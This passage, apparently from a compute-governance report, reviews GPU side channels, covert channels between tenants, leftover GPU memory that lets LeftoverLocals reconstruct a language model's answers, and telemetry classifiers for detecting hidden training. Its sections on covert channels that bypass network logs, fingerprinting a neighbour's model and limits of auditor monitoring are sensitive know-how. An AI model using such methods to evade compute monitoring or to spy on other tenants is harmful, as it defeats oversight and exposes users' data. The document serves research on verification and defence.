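Here e is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong. With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals the full bit rate, while at 50% errors, H is 1 and the channel carries no information. A channel that sends 2,000 bits a second with 5% errors has a capacity of about 1,430 bits a second.

The highest capacity on the H100 was 1,570 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in a fraction of a second. At that rate, sending the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 22 years. Tenants secretly splitting a training run could use the channel to coordinate, but they would have to exchange the updates some other way.

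More importantly, timing leakage can reveal which language model a neighbor is running, even if the neighbor doesn't cooperate. A language model launches a kernel for each small step of its computation, about 19,000 in one run of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Each model launches its kernels in a different rhythm. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 language models, with varying prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. The classifier reached an F1 score of 94.3%.

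Gu and colleagues could also count tokens, the pieces of text (about three quarters of an English word on average) that a language model processes and generates. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, in long kernels with few launches. It then generates its answer one token at a time, in short kernels with frequent launches. The observer can therefore see when the answer begins and how long it takes. For GPT-Neo, an answer of about 31 tokens took around 1.8 seconds, or nearly 0.06 seconds per token. On answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact count 97.4% of the time. Prompts are harder to measure, and some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, process the prompt too quickly for the observer to estimate its length.

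A tenant can now apparently identify a model that another tenant has deployed on the same GPU, without access to that tenant's code or data, if the model is one of a known set and the GPU has little other activity. This is more than Heim and colleagues thought possible in 2024.

The token count even allows an estimate of computation. By a common rule of thumb, writing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a 100-token answer from GPT-Neo takes

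2 × 1.3 × 10^9 × 100 = 2.6 × 10^11 operations

At the speed above, the answer takes nearly 6 seconds. If the model had a seventh of an H100, the rated capacity for that time would be about 8 × 10^14 operations, some 3,000 times more. So an estimate from the neighbor's timing would be far better than one based only on rented hours. But the operator's activity counters for the instance would also reveal most of that gap, and the operator knows whose instance it is.

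The token counts depend on the model answering one prompt at a time. If a busy service handled many prompts together, the observer could see a set of answer lengths but couldn't match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that services of that size are less likely to use MIG anyway. They also assumed that the observed neighbor was the only other tenant. When they added two more workloads that each launched 3,000 kernels a second, the capacity of the covert channel fell by half, to 770 bits a second. They didn't report how much the same noise reduced the accuracy of model identification.

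The attack also depends on the GPU generation. An H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger one, so the observer couldn't follow a language model's timing. Changing the driver version made no difference on either generation.

Gu and colleagues reported the timing leak to NVIDIA on June 30, 2025. In July, NVIDIA asked for three months of confidentiality, which it ended on October 13. It gave no details of any fix for the H100 generation, but said its newer Blackwell GPUs separate instances more strongly, which makes the delay harder to distinguish from noise. The researchers also warned AMD, whose MI300X can be divided in a similar way, although they had no MI300X to test. AMD investigated and planned to advise customers to keep following established practices against side channels.

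NVIDIA's advice to use MIG against turn-length leakage appeared at the same conference in August 2026 as the discovery of a leak through MIG. The advice is still sensible, since MIG removes the turns. But in all three cases, NVIDIA described no repair for GPUs already in use, so these leaks will probably last as long as the hardware.

### What an honest neighbor would learn

A researcher or auditor, rather than an attacker, might rent a share of a GPU to find out what the GPU is doing. The table shows how much each method would tell an observer who measures and reports honestly.

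| Method | Who | How much | What kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLB entries (Jin and colleagues) | Some other vGPU tenant | Memory activity in each turn, with no count of operations | Which of 100 websites, or whether a player is moving |
| Turn lengths (Kim and colleagues) | Some other program | GPU time used by everyone else between the observer's turns | Which of 20 image models in training, or which of 200 websites |
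| Memory barriers (Gu and colleagues) | Some other MIG instance | Timing of kernel launches, and tokens if the model answers one prompt at a time | Which of 20 language models |

The evidence in the "who" column is weak in every row. If four tenants share a GPU, the observer can't tell which of the other three is training a model, or whether two of them together produce a pattern that looks like training. Gu and colleagues say that their observer can't tell whether a delay comes from the victim or from another workload.

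The *Counter-Strike* test illustrates one way around this. The observer already knew the name of its opponent in the game. It moved its own character to give the opponent's machine a little extra work, then looked for that work on the shared GPU. An auditor could in principle do the same with a company's chatbot, by sending it requests at chosen moments and checking whether a neighbor becomes busy then. A match would connect the neighbor to a named service. Nobody in these studies tried this with an AI service, and it would work only if the service answers requests from outside, which a secret training run does not.

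Good accuracy figures for "what kind" can also mislead when the activity of interest is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tenants are training in breach of a rule, and a detector catches 94% of them but wrongly flags 6% of the others. It would flag about 9 guilty tenants and 59 innocent ones, so most flags would be false. These rates are generous, because the 94% scores come from choosing among known models on a quiet GPU, and none of the papers measured how often ordinary work looks like forbidden training.

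All three methods also require the observer to be on the same GPU. They therefore can't monitor the largest training runs, which rent whole GPUs and share them with no other tenant. To monitor smaller jobs, an auditor would need a share of every GPU it wanted to watch, which is a quarter of the capacity if each card holds four equal vGPUs. The operator normally decides where each virtual machine goes, so a dishonest operator can place the auditor next to harmless customers and run the undeclared work on other GPUs.

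The auditor's record would be hard to use as evidence. It is a list of delays that the auditor measured on its own machine. No hardware signed it, and nobody can repeat the measurement once the neighbor has finished. An operator can say that the auditor invented the numbers or that a third tenant caused the delays, and a court or treaty body would have no independent way to decide.

An honest operator could make better use of such measurements. It could run its own probe on a time-sliced GPU to supplement its other readings, and compare the results with its record of which tenants were there. It would still have to tell several busy neighbors apart, but it could calibrate the probe by pausing or moving its own test workloads. None of the three groups tested this use.

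These findings give little support to the idea that leakage itself prevents attribution, because the operator's accounts and utilization readings are just as accurate whether or not a neighbor can time its own reads. But defenses against leakage can make attribution harder for others. Kim and colleagues recount that in 2018 researchers used performance counters to spy on other programs on the same GPU, and that NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. The restriction left all unprivileged observers with less information, including well-meaning ones.

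## Timing leakage between separate GPUs

A provider can keep tenants from timing each other's turns or cache use on a shared GPU by renting out only whole GPUs. But AI servers often hold eight GPUs, and a customer who rents one shares the rest of the machine with whoever rents the others. Work on one GPU can delay work on another wherever their data passes through the same link, cache or memory.

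### Two routes out of a GPU

The faster route is NVLink, which directly connects GPUs in the same server. In the DGX-1, an older NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, NVLink gives each GPU 160 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, about five times as much as PCIe. When a program on GPU A reads data stored in GPU B's memory, the request crosses NVLink to B. The data comes from B's L2 cache if there is a copy there, or from B's memory if not, and returns over NVLink. Two tenants can slow each other down on the link or displace each other's data in B's cache.

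The other route is PCIe, which connects the GPU to the host, sometimes through a switch that several GPUs share. At the host, an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the GPU's addresses into physical addresses and blocks access to memory the GPU has no permission to use. A memory controller then reads or writes the memory chips. GPUs attached to the same processor can share one memory controller even if they have separate PCIe links and IOMMUs.

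### Another GPU's cache

One early attack between separate GPUs used the L2 cache. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) found that each GPU's L2 cache holds copies of data from that GPU's own memory, even when another GPU requested it. An observer on GPU B can therefore reserve memory on GPU A and read it over NVLink, which puts the observer's data in A's cache until another program displaces it. On the DGX-1, a read took about 630 clock cycles when the remote cache still held the data and about 950 when it didn't.

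Two cooperating programs on different GPUs passed messages this way at 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors. For the side channel, the observer recorded over time which of 256 groups of cache entries another program disturbed. A classifier then identified which of six programs was running in 99.91% of 7,200 test recordings. Dutta and colleagues also watched a small neural network in training. The average number of displaced entries rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512, and a plot of the displacements over time showed that the training made two passes through its data.

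The researchers tested the attack under easy conditions, with nothing else running and only six programs to tell apart, all NVIDIA samples such as vector addition. They didn't test it across separate virtual machines. The observer also had to reserve memory on the GPU it was watching. A customer whose virtual machine contains only its own GPU presumably can't do that, so the attack doesn't directly apply to whole-GPU rentals.

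### Congestion on NVLink

An observer can also time its own NVLink transfers, which slow down when another program uses the same connection. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), a short paper of early results by Yicheng Zhang and colleagues, used this congestion to send messages between two GPUs and to profile programs running on several GPUs. The group's longer paper, *NVBleed* (2025), added a second source of leakage, the performance counters that record NVLink traffic.

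*NVBleed* used a DGX-1 and a rented Google Cloud machine with eight V100s, the generation after the P100. Its congestion channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors, or about 51 kilobits per second of usable information by the capacity formula from the previous section. Within one virtual machine, *NVBleed* also distinguished 18 applications, including deep-learning programs. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 97.78%.

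The result that matters most for cloud customers comes from a test on Google Cloud, where the researchers could detect activity in one virtual machine from another. They could identify which 3D character the other machine was rendering in Blender, a graphics program, with F1 scores above 88%. None of the other studies in this section tested leakage between virtual machines. Because this test involved rendering, it doesn't establish how well anyone could recognize AI training from another virtual machine.

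Both machines are several generations old. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) point out in *PAGE404* that congestion attacks need to fill a link, which gets harder as links get faster. All three also worked on *NVBleed*, so they have no obvious reason to understate its findings.

### Host memory

Leaks between GPUs don't require NVLink. *Invisible Probe* (2021), by Tan and colleagues, used congestion at a shared PCIe switch. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), by Song, Cao and colleagues, found that two GPUs can interfere with each other in host memory even if each has its own IOMMU.

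An IOMMU looks up addresses in tables in host memory and keeps recent translations in a small cache. When GPU 0 writes to many different places in host memory, its IOMMU must repeatedly consult the tables. These lookups pass through the same memory controller as GPU 1's reads and apparently delay them. Neither GPU could displace the other's cached translations, because their IOMMUs had separate caches.

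Song and colleagues measured this by having the observer's GPU (GPU 1) repeatedly read a block of host memory while GPU 0 wrote to host memory at 4 gigabytes per second. GPU 1's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when GPU 0 spread its writes over a large region, but no longer than usual when it kept rewriting a small region at the same rate. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 megabytes and then leveled off. It almost vanished when GPU 0 read from host memory instead of writing to it.

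Two checks support the explanation. The delay disappeared when the researchers switched off address translation and returned, at 70 nanoseconds, when they switched it back on. On a server with two processors, a neighbor using the same memory controller added 336 nanoseconds to a read that normally took 845, while a neighbor using the other controller added 0.3. The evidence for the shared controller is stronger than the evidence for the table lookups, because the researchers couldn't observe the lookups themselves and switching off translation may change other things about a transfer.

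This is a very slow covert channel. In one test, a sender transmitted 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error, but repeat tests at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

The side channel worked on language models that were partly stored in host memory, because they were either too large for their GPU or set up as if they were. The observer estimated the length of the model's answer by timing how long the neighbor kept writing. The estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths when the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could stop by itself. Both figures count only the runs in which the observer could tell where one answer ended and the next began, which was six of nine runs with the three larger models.

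Many ordinary services would probably leak nothing this way. Song and colleagues tried hard to detect a signal from a model with 7 billion weights running on vLLM, a common program for serving language models, with an add-on that stores intermediate results in host memory. The observer did no better than chance in any of the four configurations. That service writes in short bursts, and a separate test showed no leak when writes averaged less than about 2 gigabytes per second. The researchers expect that saving checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers store during training, could produce enough sustained traffic, but they did not test training. They used workstation-class GPUs and tested separate processes, containers and user accounts, but not virtual machines.

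### Page migration on the GH200

*PAGE404* is about tenants in different MIG instances of one GPU, so it isn't strictly a case of separate GPUs. But the leak comes from how the GPU uses the host's memory, and part of it arises in driver software on the host.

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. The GPU can read host memory directly, and if it reads some data often, the machine moves that data into the GPU's own memory. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each 2-megabyte region. After 256 reads, the driver moves the 64-kilobyte block, or page, that the GPU read last. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found only 256 such counters on the whole GPU, and MIG doesn't divide them among its instances.

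One tenant's reads can therefore take over a counter that another tenant was using. The second tenant's count restarts from zero, and its page fails to move when it should. Two cooperating tenants sent 8,500 bits per second this way with 1.5% errors, and 15,500 with about 5% errors when they used two groups of counters. Leakage also occurs without displaced counters, because one driver handles every tenant's page moves and one tenant's requests can delay another's. A channel based on these delays reached 8,100 bits per second but worked in only about half the attempts.

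The delays were more useful for spying. An observer could use them to identify which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with an F1 score of 93.7%. A classifier trained on one provider's GH200 was right 72% of the time on another provider's GH200. That is far above the 5% expected from guessing, but it suggests that an auditor would need to calibrate on each kind of machine. For one small model, the observer could also estimate how many tokens the neighbor had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

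The observer could also recognize programs that didn't use the GPU. CPU work can delay page moves too, and from those delays the classifier identified, with an F1 score of 89%, which of 25 standard CPU benchmarks was running.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, arguing that the leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA's claim about tenants is also hard to reconcile with the *NVBleed* result on Google Cloud, unless NVIDIA meant only the GH200 or more recent practice.

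The tenants in these experiments ran in containers that shared one driver. Under vGPU, each tenant would have its own driver, but vGPU doesn't yet run on the GH200's Arm processor. The researchers say that tenants on separate GH200s in one machine could affect each other through a shared driver. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it.

### Which GPU caused the delay

These delays make compute use hard to attribute because a delay that appears on one piece of hardware may come from another. In the two-processor test, work on a different GPU made reads from the observer's GPU take 40% longer. An auditor who took the slowdown as a sign that the observer's own GPU was 40% busy would be wrong. Song and colleagues produced the same kind of delay, up to 210 nanoseconds, with an ordinary program that used a lot of memory and ran on the processor rather than a GPU.

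Cache timing seems more specific, since each L2 cache serves one GPU's memory. It reveals activity in that memory, which is usually, but not necessarily, the work of the same GPU's compute units. Dutta and colleagues suggest that an observer could watch every GPU in a server to find where a particular program is running. But a program on GPU C can read memory on GPU A and displace entries in A's cache while A's compute units are idle.

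The memory-controller result at least narrows down the source of a delay. Suppose a server has eight GPUs, four attached to each of its two processors, and each processor has its own memory controller. A delay of several hundred nanoseconds would then suggest that the source is one of the other three GPUs attached to the observer's processor, or a program running on that processor. Identifying which one requires pausing each candidate in turn, which an operator can do but an outside auditor can't.

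Noise makes even this difficult. On the workstation, the normal read time drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, several times the 80-nanosecond effect the researchers were looking for. They therefore compared readings taken back to back with the neighbor in two known conditions. An auditor wouldn't have known conditions to compare, because they would be trying to find out what the neighbor was doing.

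The timed puzzles that Monfared and colleagues propose could have the same problem. If a puzzle needs data from host memory or another GPU, a busy neighbor can delay the answer even though the GPU under test is idle.

### Messages that bypass the network logs

When Seferis and Fist look for a training run split between accounts that work at the same time, they rely on records of the data the accounts exchange. But two accounts with GPUs in the same server could use delays as a covert channel, and messages sent this way would not appear in any network log.

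The amount they could exchange is small compared with what training needs. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, one update is 140 gigabytes, and 100,000 updates come to 14 petabytes per account. If the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each account has to send

(14 × 10^15 bytes × 8) / (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^10 bits per second

The *NVBleed* channel carries about 7 × 10^4 bits per second, which is roughly 200,000 times too slow for this traffic. If the accounts exchange updates less often and cut the traffic 500-fold, to 28 terabytes, they still need about 29 million bits per second, or about 400 times the channel's rate. The table gives the time each channel would need at its reported rate, ignoring errors.

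| Channel | Bits per second | One update (140 GB) | Reduced traffic for the whole run (28 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 1,800 years | 355,000 years |
| Page-migration counters, within one GPU (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 15,500 | 2.3 years | 460 years |
| NVLink congestion (*NVBleed*) | 70,590 | 184 days | 100 years |
| Another GPU's cache (Dutta and colleagues) | 31.6 million | 10 hours | 82 days |

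The last row is an exception if the reported rate is right, but there is some reason to doubt that rate. The researchers used four groups of cache entries in parallel, so each group would have to carry 7.9 million bits per second. On a P100 running at around 1.4 gigahertz, that allows about 180 clock cycles per bit, but a single remote read took at least 630. The rate may be in megabits rather than megabytes per second, in which case the 28 terabytes would take about 1.8 years. The channel also requires both accounts to have access to memory on the same GPU, which separate whole-GPU rentals shouldn't give them.

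Two accounts that split the GPUs in each of 1,000 servers evenly could in theory use 1,000 NVLink channels in parallel and send about 70 million bits per second. That is enough for one account's reduced traffic, but ordinary training needs about 200 times more. In practice, heavy traffic from each account's own training would obscure much of the signal on those links. The arrangement would also be easy for an honest operator to notice, because its placement records would show the same two customers together on 1,000 machines.

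Even the host-memory channel is fast enough for short messages. It could send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds, and the receiving account could use the key to unlock a file it had downloaded openly. Two accounts could also use such a channel to agree on when to start a job or how to divide the work. A clean network log therefore can't prove that two tenants on the same server never communicated. It is much better evidence that they didn't train one large model together, provided that the log covers all their ordinary traffic.

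## Data left behind in GPU memory

Data left in GPU memory can reveal the content of a neighbor's work, such as an image, an encryption key or a chatbot's answer, while a delay shows only that the neighbor was busy. Leftover data could therefore give an investigator better evidence than timing, but only if nothing has cleared it. Whether it survives depends on the kind of memory, the GPU's settings and how the provider shares the GPU.

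### From allocation to reuse

Suppose a program requests a gigabyte of the GPU's main memory, called global memory. The driver finds free pages and returns their addresses. The program copies in its data and launches a kernel, whose threads load the pieces they need into two much smaller stores inside each compute unit. Registers hold the numbers a thread is using at that moment. Local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory, holds data that a group of threads works on together, and is typically 16 to 64 kilobytes per compute unit. The threads write their results to global memory, and the program copies them to the host and releases the gigabyte.

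A driver can release memory by marking its pages as free, without changing their contents. If another program gets the same pages and reads them before writing to them, it sees the old data. Operating systems prevent this in the host's memory by guaranteeing that a program finds only zeros in pages it hasn't yet written to. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) points out that GPUs gave no such guarantee.

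In *CUDA Leaks* (2013), Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani tested when one program could read another's data on two NVIDIA GPUs.

- Local memory leaked completely while the first program was still running, because nothing cleared it when the GPU switched between the two programs' kernels. NVIDIA's software did clear it before the first program exited.
- Global memory leaked after the first program had ended. The second program recovered everything if it requested exactly as much memory as the first had released, and only part of it otherwise.
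- A program that demanded more registers than the GPU had received some global memory as a substitute. On one of the two GPUs, this included memory that another program was still using.

They also ran a program that encrypted the same text over and over. A second program found the text or part of the key in 30% of attempts on one GPU and 12% on the other.

### Recovering images and web pages

Browsers leave pictures of web pages in GPU memory, and these are easy to interpret. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that neither NVIDIA's nor AMD's GPUs cleared newly allocated memory pages. By comparing the leftover data with known web pages, they identified the pages a user had visited with up to 95.4% accuracy.

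Zhou and colleagues recovered the images themselves. GPU memory doesn't record where an image begins or how wide it is, but neighboring rows are usually similar, so the data has a repeating pattern whose period is the image's width. From one Gmail session in Chrome, they recovered 113 image fragments, including the account's email address and subject lines. In a test with a bank's website, they recovered the account balance.

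Renting a whole GPU didn't necessarily stop the next user from reading leftover data. In 2014, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, attached an NVIDIA GPU to one virtual machine, wrote recognizable text into its memory, destroyed the machine and attached the GPU to a new one. The new machine could read the text if error correction was off. With error correction on, the driver cleared the memory when it loaded, apparently only because error correction needs memory to start from known values. If an option kept the driver loaded between programs, the memory wasn't cleared, and one user of a machine could read another's data even with error correction on. A full restart of the physical machine removed the data in every test.

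Amazon's GPU machines had error correction on by default, but customers could turn it off. Amazon's security team told the researchers that it already dealt with the problem before giving a machine to a new customer. The researchers found no leak between Amazon customers, but they couldn't arrange to get the same physical GPU twice.

The same logic applies to other ways of sharing a GPU. None of these early studies tested vGPU or MIG, so those two rows of the table are inferred from how the sharing works.

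| Arrangement | Global memory | Local memory and registers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs under one driver | Early GPUs left released data for the next program | Early NVIDIA GPUs left local memory readable between kernels |
| vGPU | A tenant keeps its block until the operator destroys the vGPU; the next tenant to get the block could read anything left uncleared | Another tenant uses them every few milliseconds, so the GPU must clear or replace their contents at each switch |
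| MIG, between GPU instances | Separate while the partition stands; the risk comes when the operator reassigns an instance or redraws the partition | Same as global memory |
| Whole-GPU passthrough | Data survived a change of virtual machine in lab tests | No other tenant uses them until the rental ends |

(The translation-buffer entries that survive a vGPU turn are residual state too, but they hold addresses, not a customer's data.)

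### LeftoverLocals

Researchers had known for a decade that local memory could leak on NVIDIA GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that GPUs from several other manufacturers still didn't clear it reliably. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not on Intel's. Google then reported it on some GPUs from Imagination, which designs graphics processors for phones. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices weren't affected.

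The amount that leaks depends on how much local memory the GPU has. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes each:

84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 megabytes

An observer could copy all of this each time it launched a kernel. Trail of Bits used a language model with 7 billion weights and about 33 layers, so copying once per layer gives about 181 megabytes per query.

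This is only a small part of the data the model uses, but it was enough to reconstruct the model's answers. Roughly half of the leaked data was weights, which an observer could use to identify a publicly available model and download the rest of its weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies a large matrix of weights, 128 megabytes here, by a short list of numbers that represents the text so far. That list was only 4 kilobytes, so it fit in local memory and leaked in full. The observer repeated this multiplication with the leaked list and the downloaded weights, and got the same next token as the user. Doing this for every token produced the whole answer.

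The reconstruction repeated a token when the observer's kernel ran twice in a row and missed one when the kernel ran too late. A slightly damaged list sometimes gave a related word instead of the correct one, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name.

The researchers made the demonstration easier by replacing the program's routine for the last multiplication with their own version, which kept the entire list in local memory. They argue that optimized software normally works this way and that a more complicated attack could have worked without the change. The user also had to be running a public model, and the observer had to be active on the same GPU at the same time. Reading leftover local memory leaves no log entry, so a victim would have almost no way to discover it afterwards.

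CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure among vendors, noted that tests hadn't shown the fault on NVIDIA devices. This is limited reassurance, because the paper version, also titled *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), lists only one NVIDIA card, a desktop RTX 4070, and no data-center GPUs. The main evidence for NVIDIA's data-center products is the company's own statement, which is plausible because earlier studies had given NVIDIA years of warning.

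### Fixes and later findings

Apple told Trail of Bits that its A17 and M3 processors contained fixes, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked data in January 2024. Qualcomm patched some devices, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023.

AMD's response matters more for data centers. *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. An administrator has to turn it on. It is off by default because it slows down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. An up-to-date driver therefore doesn't prove that a machine has the protection. Running one program at a time also makes activity easier to attribute, as time slicing does.

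As of its revision of July 18, 2025, AMD's bulletin gave this status for data-center GPUs:

| GPU | Between virtual machines | Within one machine |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Host driver update, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD's GPU computing software) |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI210 | Host driver and firmware update, June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI25, V520, V620, V710 | Contact AMD | Contact AMD |

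The fix for the MI210 came 17 months after the disclosure, and fixes for some desktop cards still had a target date of October 2025.

Trail of Bits guessed that shared cloud GPUs were probably safe because vGPU and AMD's MxGPU physically partition the chip. Physical partitioning describes MIG much better than vGPU, whose tenants take turns on the same compute units. AMD's separate fixes for leaks between virtual machines suggest the guess was too optimistic for AMD's products.

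Memory also has to be cleared before another tenant's kernel runs. Trail of Bits found that one open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared local memory after a computation, but used a separate kernel to do it. Another tenant's kernel could run before the clearing kernel and read the data.

Global memory also still leaks on some systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalog of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes insufficient clearing of GPU global memory, which could let a later program read data left there. It lists the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

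Recent NVIDIA drivers probably clear released global memory before anyone reuses it, but the public evidence is thin. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, one participant says he believes newer versions of CUDA do this. The delay in the title is consistent with clearing but doesn't prove it, because an A10 can write about 600 gigabytes per second and should overwrite 16 gigabytes in less than 30 milliseconds. Under vGPU, as with error correction, some clearing happens for reasons unrelated to privacy. Zhi Wang's *gpu: nova-core* patch (2025), a proposal for a Linux driver, clears the GPU's memory at startup when vGPU is on, because the GPU's firmware otherwise hangs. Clearing at startup doesn't show whether a block is also cleared when it passes from one tenant to another while the GPU keeps running.

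### Leftovers as evidence of past use

An investigator who examined a GPU's uncleared memory might learn more about the kind of work it had run than from any utilization reading. Training keeps a gradient for each weight, and common methods also keep one or two running averages per weight. Inference needs none of these. A set of model weights next to several blocks of the same size would therefore be a fairly good sign of training. None of these studies looked for such a pattern, but recovering it seems no harder than recovering an image of unknown width.

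Leftover data is much worse evidence of who used the GPU. Zhou and colleagues had an unusually easy case, because they loaded 29 known photographs themselves and then searched the memory for them. They found all 29 at full size, along with 18 images they hadn't loaded, which they suspected came from other programs running at the same time. So 38% of the recovered images had an unknown source. In repeat tests with smaller versions of the photographs, that share ranged from 19% to 49%.

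To connect leftover data to a particular program, Zhou and colleagues had to fill the memory with a known value beforehand and keep checking which programs were running. They therefore needed a separate record of the GPU's users. An investigator can't identify the users from leftover data without such a record, and an operator who already has one hardly needs the data for that purpose.

Memory contents also have no timestamp. An investigator who knows when the memory was last cleared can infer that the data arrived after that, but not how much later.

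Leftover data also doesn't show how much computation a tenant used. Di Pietro and colleagues could recover only the final state of a program's memory. A training run leaves one set of weights whether it lasted three hours or thirty days, though a leftover step counter could indicate its length. Later jobs may also have overwritten everything that earlier ones left.

Copying the memory while work is running would help with large, stable data such as model weights, but it would miss anything short-lived. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows, to gain access to all of a workstation GPU's memory. Copying everything took more than 10 seconds, but the encryption keys the attackers wanted were there for less than a millisecond, so they had to work out in advance where a key would appear.

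Collecting the evidence can also damage it. Maurice and colleagues cite an earlier forensic warning that reading GPU memory through CUDA might change its contents. In their own tests, reloading the driver erased the data when error correction was on. When Zhou and colleagues passed an AMD card from one virtual machine to another, they recovered 25 of the 29 photographs intact, while two were incomplete and two were gone.

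Someone could also plant the evidence, because nothing in the memory shows which program wrote a value. Most of these experiments began with a program writing recognizable values into GPU memory for another program to find. A tenant could write a copy of a public model's weights and some made-up gradients in the same way, then release the GPU. An operator could do this even more easily, and could also erase real evidence by cutting the power.

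Reconstructed text can contain errors that are hard to notice. LeftoverLocals produced "Facebook" in place of the correct company's name, and the sentence still made sense. Someone reading the stolen answer would probably get the gist, but a court considering whether the answer named a particular company could be misled.

### Clearing and record keeping

Clearing memory protects the previous tenant but also removes whatever an investigator might have found. The loss to investigators is small, because the next customer is the person most likely to read leftover data, the data could belong to anyone who used the GPU before, and a guilty tenant could erase it before leaving. Leaving memory uncleared would also expose the data of many innocent tenants.

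A log designed as evidence records the missing facts. Each entry can give the customer's account, the GPU or instance, the start and end times, and the activity readings, without any of the customer's data. It can also include a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint, so an outside party that holds a recent one can detect the change. But if the operator leaves out a job or enters the wrong customer to begin with, the log will be false and its fingerprints will still be consistent.

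Clearing memory can itself provide useful records. In the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's GPUs, the driver signs commands to overwrite memory whenever a program releases it, and a security processor on the GPU checks the signature before carrying them out, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The commands aren't encrypted, so the host can observe the clearing. The paper treats this as a weakness, but an operator could presumably use it to record when a tenant released memory, and perhaps how much, without seeing the contents. A verifier would need a better-protected version, because the host can tamper with the signals that report the end of each clearing. The record would also cover only memory, not how much the tenant computed.

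## Detecting hidden training from the GPU's own readings

The best evidence that covert repurposing can be detected comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Its classifier uses nine ordinary NVML readings, sampled once a second, to tell whether a GPU is training a model, and it was right about 98% of the time. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had expected that such classification would probably be difficult, and Monfared and colleagues had turned to other signals because current GPUs supply little telemetry that a verifier can trust. The 98% result weighs heavily against a general claim that hidden training can't be detected, but Rahman and Tajdari describe no test on a GPU that several tenants share.

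### From nine readings to one answer

The nine readings are GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the compute units and of the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Every NVIDIA GPU since the P100's generation supplies them. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the customer's work, and they contain none of the customer's code, data or weights.

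The classifier works on short stretches of readings called windows, usually 30 seconds long. A 30-second window holds 270 numbers, which the software condenses into 166 features:

- 117 features summarize each reading separately, with 13 statistics per reading, such as its average, spread and highest value.
- 15 features measure how closely utilization, power and memory resemble their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier.
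- The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilization, the trend in memory use, the regularity with which power rises and falls, and the share of time the GPU is idle.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then turns the features into a probability that the GPU is training. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, until it reaches an answer. The trees learn from different random samples of the labeled examples, so they make different errors, and combining their answers cancels out many of these errors. Whoever runs the classifier chooses how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for covert training might set a lower threshold than a provider that doesn't want to bother its customers.

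The version meant for deployment uses two forests, one to separate AI work from everything else and a second to separate training from inference. The second forest relies on how the readings change over time. It doesn't use the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, which depend a lot on the GPU model.

### Why training leaves a trace

Inference needs only a forward pass, which computes the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out the changes to the weights, and an optimizer update, which applies them. Since the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation and energy as running inference on it. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 42 billion operations per token instead of 14 billion. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can spread this energy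 use over time or train less, but can't avoid it.

This physical argument is sound, but a monitor can't use it directly to detect training, because NVML doesn't report how many tokens a GPU has processed. A GPU that trains on 1,000 tokens a second does about as much arithmetic as one that runs inference on 3,000. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range of training. The classifier therefore needs patterns over time.

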